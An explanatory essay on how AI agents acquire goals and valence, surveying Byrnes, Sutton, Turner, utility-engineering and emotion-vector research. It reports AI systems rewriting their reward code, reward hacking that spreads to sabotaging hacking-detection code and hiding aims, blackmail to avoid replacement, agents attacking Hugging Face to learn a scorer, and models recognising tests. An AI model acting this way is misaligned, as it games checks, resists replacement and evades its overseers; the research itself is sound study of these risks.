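Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a related design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The design includes an intrinsic-cost module, which measures the agent's discomfort at each moment and which learning cannot change. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. The agent uses a world model to imagine the results of different actions and chooses the actions with the least total predicted discomfort. LeCun suggested that the fixed module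 could make a robot comfortable when it stands upright, has plenty of energy, or sees that people nearby are happy.

LeCun's paper described this module but did not build it. Engineers have made more progress with the world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and, after further training on robot data, could plan the movements of a robot arm. But the researchers gave it a picture of the result they wanted, and it planned movements to minimise the distance from that picture. That distance is nothing like hunger or pain. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops world models.

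In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn more from the measured consequences of their actions than from people's opinions of their answers. An agent that helps someone get fit might use her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward, and her reports of how satisfied she was would correct the network over time. Silver and Sutton let the source of valence change so that people can correct it, unlike LeCun, who fixes it to prevent drift.

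Byrnes calls both proposals "fundamentally doomed", though he gives the three researchers credit for having proposals at all. His point about lying applies to each. A module that detects happiness responds to smiles, which an agent could produce by deceiving people. Heart rate and sleep are harder to fake, but the fitness agent could still frighten its user into saying she was satisfied. Silver and Sutton answer that people would notice the trouble and correct the reward before it did much harm. That is reasonable for an agent that cannot mislead its users or block the correction, but Byrnes is worried about agents that can.

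Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, was more interested in what emotions contribute to competence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described a man who, like Elliot, had lost his emotions through brain damage and could no longer make decisions, taking hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a value function, which indicates how well things are going before the outcome is known, as when a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. He did not present a design based on this idea. The idea also gives no reason to build feelings into a machine, because programs have used value functions for decades without anyone supposing that they felt anything.

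### Artificial curiosity

A reward teaches an agent nothing until the agent comes across it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and an agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever gets that far. Artificial curiosity, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, gives the agent a bonus for finding things it cannot yet predict:

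total reward = task reward + β × (outcome − prediction)²

Here β sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. As the agent learns to predict what happens in one room, the bonus there shrinks, so the agent can get more reward by going somewhere new.

But some things never become predictable. Suppose an agent can press a switch that always turns on a lamp, or watch a screen that turns black or white at random. The lamp coming on and the screen turning white each count as 1, and the alternatives count as 0. The agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both. After each press, it moves its prediction for the lamp halfway towards the outcome, which is always 1. For the screen, 0.5 remains the best prediction.

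| Try | Lamp: squared error | Screen: squared error | Lamp: fall in error | Screen: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0 |

If the bonus is the squared error, the agent soon stops earning it from the lamp but keeps earning it from the screen, so it stays at the screen. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. A curious agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze when the television was there.

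One remedy, also Schmidhuber's, is to reward the *fall* in error. The agent then earns nothing from the screen, but it earns a bonus from the lamp for as long as it is still learning about the lamp. But progress is difficult to measure when an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. In another 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues had the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network that takes the current picture as input. This output does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can learn to predict it for any picture it sees often, and a large error indicates an unfamiliar picture. Their agent beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, though a screen that never repeated a picture might still distract it.

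Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need curiosity early on, when it knows too little to see why information is useful. Designers could perhaps turn curiosity off later, because a competent agent would look for information to achieve its other goals. He doubts that curiosity alone would be enough, since an agent might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Newborn babies seem to have brainstem circuits that direct their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AI to need something similar. This fits James's view of interest, but designers can also direct learning by choosing the data, as DINO's designers did.

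### Finding the human drives

Byrnes's main reason for studying human drives is that they sometimes produce kind people. *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his call for research, describes our social instincts as an apparent "existence proof" that a reward function need not produce a ruthless agent. To copy those instincts, researchers would first have to identify them. Hunger is one of the easier drives to copy, because researchers already have formulas for homeostatic reward. Compassion is much harder, because a circuit in the brainstem has no obvious way to detect that a friend is sad.

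Sutskever raised the same puzzle in his interview. He could see how evolution might make us like a smell, but not how it makes us want other people to think well of us, because the brain needs a great deal of processing to judge whether they do. He considered whether genes might reward activity at a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected the idea because when a child loses half of the brain, its functions can move to the other half.

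In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that the human brain contains two social rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of us, and he believes it grows into pride and a wish to follow social norms. He says the hypothesis still needs experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring.

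The evidence from animals supports only part of this. Byrnes points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise parenting, and others that organise aggression. This is good evidence that the steering system affects social behaviour, but it falls far short of specifying compassion. He also argues that every human motive, including the desire for justice, must ultimately come from the steering system. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This shows that one kind of algorithm needs a reward, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply all human rewards.

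Defenders can answer that a partial copy might be enough. Byrnes hopes that a fifth of the circuitry might account for four-fifths of human social behaviour. But he concedes that a machine built this way would differ from every human who has ever lived. Its designers could not then point to the fact that people with the same drives are usually safe as evidence that the machine was safe too. They would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral values.

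### The same drives in a different life

Human behaviour depends on both the right drives and upbringing. A wolf or chimpanzee raised in a loving family does not become like a human child, and the severe neglect of children in Romanian orphanages showed that the right drives are not enough without a good upbringing. An AI would grow up without a human body, at a different speed, and probably with far more power than the people around it. Byrnes therefore warns against assuming that an AI with human drives would behave like a human.

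The machine might sympathise with the wrong things. Byrnes thinks human sympathy relies on innate detectors for things like faces and voices. Those detectors don't fully determine what people sympathise with, since some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. A machine with similar detectors might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears or feel nothing for people. Designers could tune the detectors to human beings, but the machine might still learn to shut out sympathy when it is unpleasant, as people do.

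Sympathy could also be too strong. An agent that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent this, because it should make the agent take pride in being honest and respecting what people want. He argues that sympathy would dominate if strong enough and have no effect if weak enough, so some setting in between should work. He admits this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

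A harder objection is that people may be honest mainly because they might get caught, in which case a machine that could always avoid detection would have no reason to be honest. Byrnes takes this seriously because, when he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out. But the thought of being found out worries him even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, whereas he is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he is right. He concludes that what he really cares about is being an honest person. People can also care about how they would look to a fictional character, whose opinion they cannot manipulate.

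Byrnes thinks that pride of this sort could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. He suggests starting with an innate dislike of confusion. The agent would then come to admire people who explain things clearly, and eventually take pride in doing so itself. The evidence is mostly introspection by one man who considers himself unusually scrupulous, and Byrnes himself raises the objection that the plan resembles a Rube Goldberg machine. It remains a hypothesis about how honesty might develop, because nobody has tested it in an AI system.

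### An agent that wants its own reward

AI researchers call it "wireheading" when an agent, like Olds's rat, pursues its reward signal instead of the things the signal was meant to encourage.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explained in a 2022 paper why a capable learner might do this. In their example, a box displays a number showing how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, because its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If it wants reward, it will then keep using the paper and try to stop anyone from taking it away.

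Byrnes replies that an agent of the kind he describes judges a plan by the valence of the thought of it, not by how much reward the plan will bring. That valence depends on what the agent's predictors have learned so far. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him almost indifferent. His predictors have learned from experience, not from neuroscience papers, so he would have to use cocaine to become addicted. An agent might similarly know that it could rewrite its reward but have no desire to do so.

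This answer makes wireheading less likely but does not rule it out. Most people want to feel good to some extent, alongside the other things they care about, and Byrnes thinks such a weak desire would be hard to keep out of an AI. He suggests that timing could help, because once an agent's predictors account for its rewards by things in the world, such as a person's welfare, little prediction error remains to make the agent value the idea of "reward" itself. A simpler precaution is to keep the agent from observing its reward, though that fails if the agent finds the reward value in its own memory.

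The predictors have to keep learning from the reward, or the agent's values will stay as crude as they were at the start. But if their predictions matched the reward perfectly, the agent would value anything that triggered the reward signal, including tampering with it. Such tampering, called wireheading, could be harmful because the agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or repairing the fault. For safety, Byrnes therefore wants the learned goals to differ somewhat from the reward, although this difference can also produce unintended goals.

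An experiment shows that language models can tamper with their rewards, but only under favourable conditions. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then small acts of cheating. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code to raise its own score in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials.

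## Goals that AI systems acquire through training

The model that rewrote its own reward code had learned much about code before it received any reward. James thought a creature's interests come first and decide what experience teaches it. Language models reverse that order, because developers first train them to predict text about almost everything and then train them towards particular ends. Researchers disagree about whether these models have goals, and about which part of the training would have supplied them.

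### What each stage of training could contribute

The first stage, pretraining, is self-supervised learning on a huge collection of text. The network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Much of the text is about people who want things. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a network can predict the story better if it represents the character's state. Pretraining could therefore give a network representations of many goals without giving it any of those goals.

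In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score serves as the reward for the language model. After this training, a language model that could continue any kind of text usually writes as a helpful assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare this assistant to a character in a novel and the language model to the author. Preference training might give the character lasting aims, such as being useful and honest, or it might only produce a habit of writing what the raters like.

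Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The reward can depend on the outcome of a long series of steps, much as a rat's food depends on a series of turns in a maze. This training could teach a model to keep working towards a result when its first attempt fails.

### Sutton's argument that prediction supplies no goal

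Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, thinks that pretraining contributes no goal at all. He argued this in September 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A goal makes some actions better than others because of what happens as a result.
3. Predicting the next token has no effect on what comes next in the text.
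4. A system that only predicts text therefore has no goal, and nothing makes one thing it could say better than another.

The third step is right about pretraining. A network with the goal of predicting accurately might look for easy text, but during pretraining it has no influence over the text it gets. The conclusion applies less to current models, because their training goes beyond prediction. Patel objected that a model which wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that in mathematics such models can have the goal of finding a proof, but he doubted that the method would extend to the physical world, where a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions.

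Sutton puts goals first, but he does not hold the strong selection claim. He told Patel that an agent learns how the world works from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of this. In his view, an agent needs a goal to tell good actions from bad ones, but not to learn what its actions lead to.

Two roboticists had made a similar argument about prediction a decade earlier. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. They argue that statistics about the world cannot reveal which states are desirable, whereas reward can. They also proved that any reward function can take this form:

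r = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

Here c is the agent's situation, a is its action, h(c) is the goal that the situation calls for, and f(a) is the action's effect. The last two terms are adjustments that depend only on the situation or only on the action. If a robot reaches for a cup, h(c) might be the cup's position and f(a) the final position of the robot's hand. A miss of three centimetres makes the first term −9, and a successful reach makes it 0. In one experiment, Rolf and Asada rewarded a simulated learner only for visually striking events, and it came to treat objects as goals and its own hand as the thing to move.

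The proof shows that a learner could extract goals from rewards. But every reward function can take this form, so finding it in an agent's reward is no evidence that the agent represents a goal.

### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that reward shapes behaviour but denies that a trained agent must want it. He made the case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the simplest version of the training method he discusses, the program changes the network after each action by

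Δθ = α × R × ∇log π(a)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the step, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The last term, ∇log π(a), is the direction of change that makes that action more probable.

Suppose a network has one adjustable number, θ, which starts at 0. The network turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is initially 0.5. The learning rate, α, is 1, and each left turn earns a reward of 1. After one left turn, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of turning left becomes 0.62. After another, θ rises by 0.38 and the probability becomes 0.71. A right turn earns no reward and leaves θ unchanged. The training program uses reward only to scale the changes to θ, and the network never receives it as an input. If the programmer now removes the reward and stops the training, the network still turns left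 71 per cent of the time.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would qualify if it passed up the pizza whenever it could get the reward some other way. The update rule strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, which might be an attraction to pizza or a habit of opening boxes, so it need not produce an attraction to reward.

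*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state. In a driving test, the examiner's mark sheet is a success metric, while the learner's target state might be having the car in a parking space. The essay argues that people are born with few target states and learn most of the ones they have from feedback.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, in which reward builds up many partly separate influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard is active in situations like those that formed it. An agent rewarded for cleaning kitchens and answering the telephone might acquire a shard for each, and when the phone rings in a dirty kitchen, its behaviour would depend on which shard is stronger. This is a plausible account of how one system could have several goals that sometimes conflict. But a theorist who can add shards freely can explain almost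 any behaviour after the fact, so the theory needs a way to identify shards in advance.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim to training methods like the one above, in which the agent does not choose plans by predicting their rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent, with its camera and box, does choose plans that way. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models make the question harder because they have learned about rewards, graders and tests from text. A model that cheats on a programming test may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned to make tests pass. To find out which, an experimenter would have to give the model a test that earns no reward when passed.

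### The coin at the end of the level

Training may not produce the intended goal even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent often ran to the end without collecting it.

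Every training level had given the same reward for going to the coin as for going to the wall, so the reward could not favour one disposition over the other, and the agent acquired the wrong one. Greater variety in training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went to coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, an algorithm that extended the right concept to the new levels without any reward information from them.

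These results do not show that the agent represented a goal, since it could have reached the wall just by running right and jumping over obstacles.

### Preferences that nobody wrote

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have acquired whole systems of values without anyone intending it. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and put them in pairs to 23 models. The model had to say which of the two it would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". Because models may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices:

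P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, a model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted the formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A simple readout of the network's internal activity predicted the utilities nearly as well as the choices did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

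Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers modelled the utility of N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b, with a and b fitted to the model's choices. If a is 1 for both of two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first have the same utility as one in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this measure, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

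Different models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their pretraining data overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, before and after the later stages of training. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated, though the finished model had a weaker preference for harmful activities. This suggests that many of a model's stated preferences come from learning to predict text and that later training changes only some of them.

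The forced choice may exaggerate how much the models prefer anything, because they cannot decline to choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that models state with those they follow in particular cases, excluded Claude from that comparison because it stayed neutral when asked for its principles. But forcing a model to answer does not make its answers consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found survives translation into seven languages, different wording and added unrelated text, although, according to the paper's subtitle, "deployment context" still reshapes a model's preferences.

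A model could also give consistent answers by accurately predicting how a certain sort of person would rank the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore tested whether models would work for what they prefer, much as an experimenter tests whether a rat will press a lever for food. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write two versions of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The models were told that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked high for one version and low for the other. Three other language models judged the two versions without seeing which outcome had been promised.

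| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings made no reliable difference to the quality of their work. The models could do better work, since they did when asked directly for more effort, and they did not simply ignore the promises, since they wrote worse when the cause was harmful. A defender of Mazeika can reply that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. This is possible, but the same doubt would apply to the harmful causes. A represented goal would have to motivate a model's work, and it seems that a model can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking doing so.

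Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that the consistency of models' preference judgments depends on the question (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). They asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If someone would pay £300 for one flight and £250 for another, she should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus £50, but the models' answers often did not add up this way. The models were estimating a person's preferences rather than their own, so the finding does not refute Mazeika's result.

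### Giving a language model a goal

Most users give a language model a goal by describing it in the prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from skill by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue that goal. A model would score low if it measured blocks accurately when that was the whole task, but carelessly when it had to build a tower from them. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

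Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through text mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change how well the model did. It also succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Pretraining may have made the key attractive because keys are so often useful in stories and games, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

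Arghal and colleagues then trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. This is better evidence of a represented goal than anything in CoinRun, though it does not prove that the model used the map to choose its moves. The goal also came from the prompt, and the model had acquired through training the ability and inclination to take on a goal that someone describes to it.

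### From cheating to sabotage

A model can also learn more from training than the task that earns the reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a signal that all its tests had passed.

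The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it started to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. It also reasoned about hiding its aims and cooperated with imaginary criminals. Ordinary preference training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks.

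In another version of the experiment, the prompt told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions rewarded the same tricks, so the result strongly supports Turner's view that reward does not determine what an agent learns from it. Pretraining had probably led the model to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so that a model that cheats against instructions learns to write as a dishonest character, while one with permission does not.

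METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### Emotions inside a language model

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has internal representations of emotions, and they affect what it does. To find them, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the network's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to one emotion, such as desperation.

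These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded happy. The vectors differed most along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and their positions on it correlated closely (0.81) with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because simpler programs can extract much the same pattern from emotion words.

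The steering experiments, in which researchers added a vector to the network's activations, are more important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

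Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5 per cent when the researchers suppressed desperation to about 70 per cent when they increased it.

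Steering puts the network into an artificial state, so it is better evidence of what the vectors can do than of what they normally do. But even without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about the emotions of biological brains.

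### Whether any of this is valence

A network can represent an emotion without having it, as a novelist can describe a character's terror while feeling calm. Much of what Sofroniew and colleagues found is representation of this kind. The vectors are active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's, and they track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant and did not find one, although the model may be able to recover such a state from earlier text when needed.

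The steering results are also evidence of a signal that directs behaviour. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines three studies that claim to have found functional valence in language models, meaning states that function as pleasure and displeasure do, whether or not the model feels them. It argues that valence must consist of states that occur at a particular time and vary in intensity, as the pain of a stubbed toe starts sharply and then fades. The studies it reviews did find temporary activity in the networks, which is the kind of thing valence could consist of. Claude's "desperate" vector also changed over time, becoming more active as the model's attempts at an impossible programming task failed and less active once a trick had passed the tests.

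The "blissful" vector is a reasonable candidate for positive valence in the thin sense in which sugar has positive valence for a bacterium, because it inclines the model towards an activity. The case that valence in general causes the model's behaviour is weaker. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so whether an emotion was pleasant did not predict its effect. The kind of state mattered as well as whether it was positive or negative, as with Garcia's rats.

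The training reward is a weaker candidate for the model's valence than these vectors. It is no longer present when people use the model. Unless it also produced some state inside the network, it changed what the model tended to do without ever being good or bad for the model.

None of these experiments shows that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their findings do not imply it. The model's own remarks are little help, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them. For example, when asked about being withdrawn from service, the finished model wrote that there was something unsettling about obsolescence.

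### What to write, what to reward and what to check

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. If Sutton is right, a document like this is only more text to imitate until following it has consequences that the system can learn from. On Turner's view it has a larger role, provided that training strengthens the tendency to follow the document rather than another tendency that earns the same reward. Language models have an advantage over the CoinRun agent because developers can tell them in words that the coin matters and the wall does not. In MacDiarmid's experiment, a single sentence giving permission had a large effect.

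Mazeika and colleagues worry that such instructions may leave a model's underlying preferences unchanged. They propose changing the preferences directly. They trained a model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even on new questions. This approach makes sense if preferences guide behaviour. If Zhou and Ackerman are right that they often do not, a developer could correct a model's preferences and the model could still behave badly when carrying out tasks.

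Sutton's argument supports his and Silver's proposal to base rewards on measured consequences. That would not be enough, because the reward in CoinRun came from a real consequence in the game and the agent still learned an unintended goal. A designer who accepts Turner's account would also vary the training situations until the unwanted dispositions earn less reward than the intended one. This is easy with a coin but much harder with honesty because, as Byrnes points out, lies can go undetected.

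On any of these views, a developer has to check what a model has learned, since good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal. The most direct test is to create a situation where the possible goals lead to different actions, as the researchers did by moving the coin. But a capable model may recognise such a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the final version recognised it as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Reading the model's reasoning is not a complete check either. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased the model's desperation in the programming tasks, it cheated more, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, and the increased desperation was visible only in the network's internal activity.
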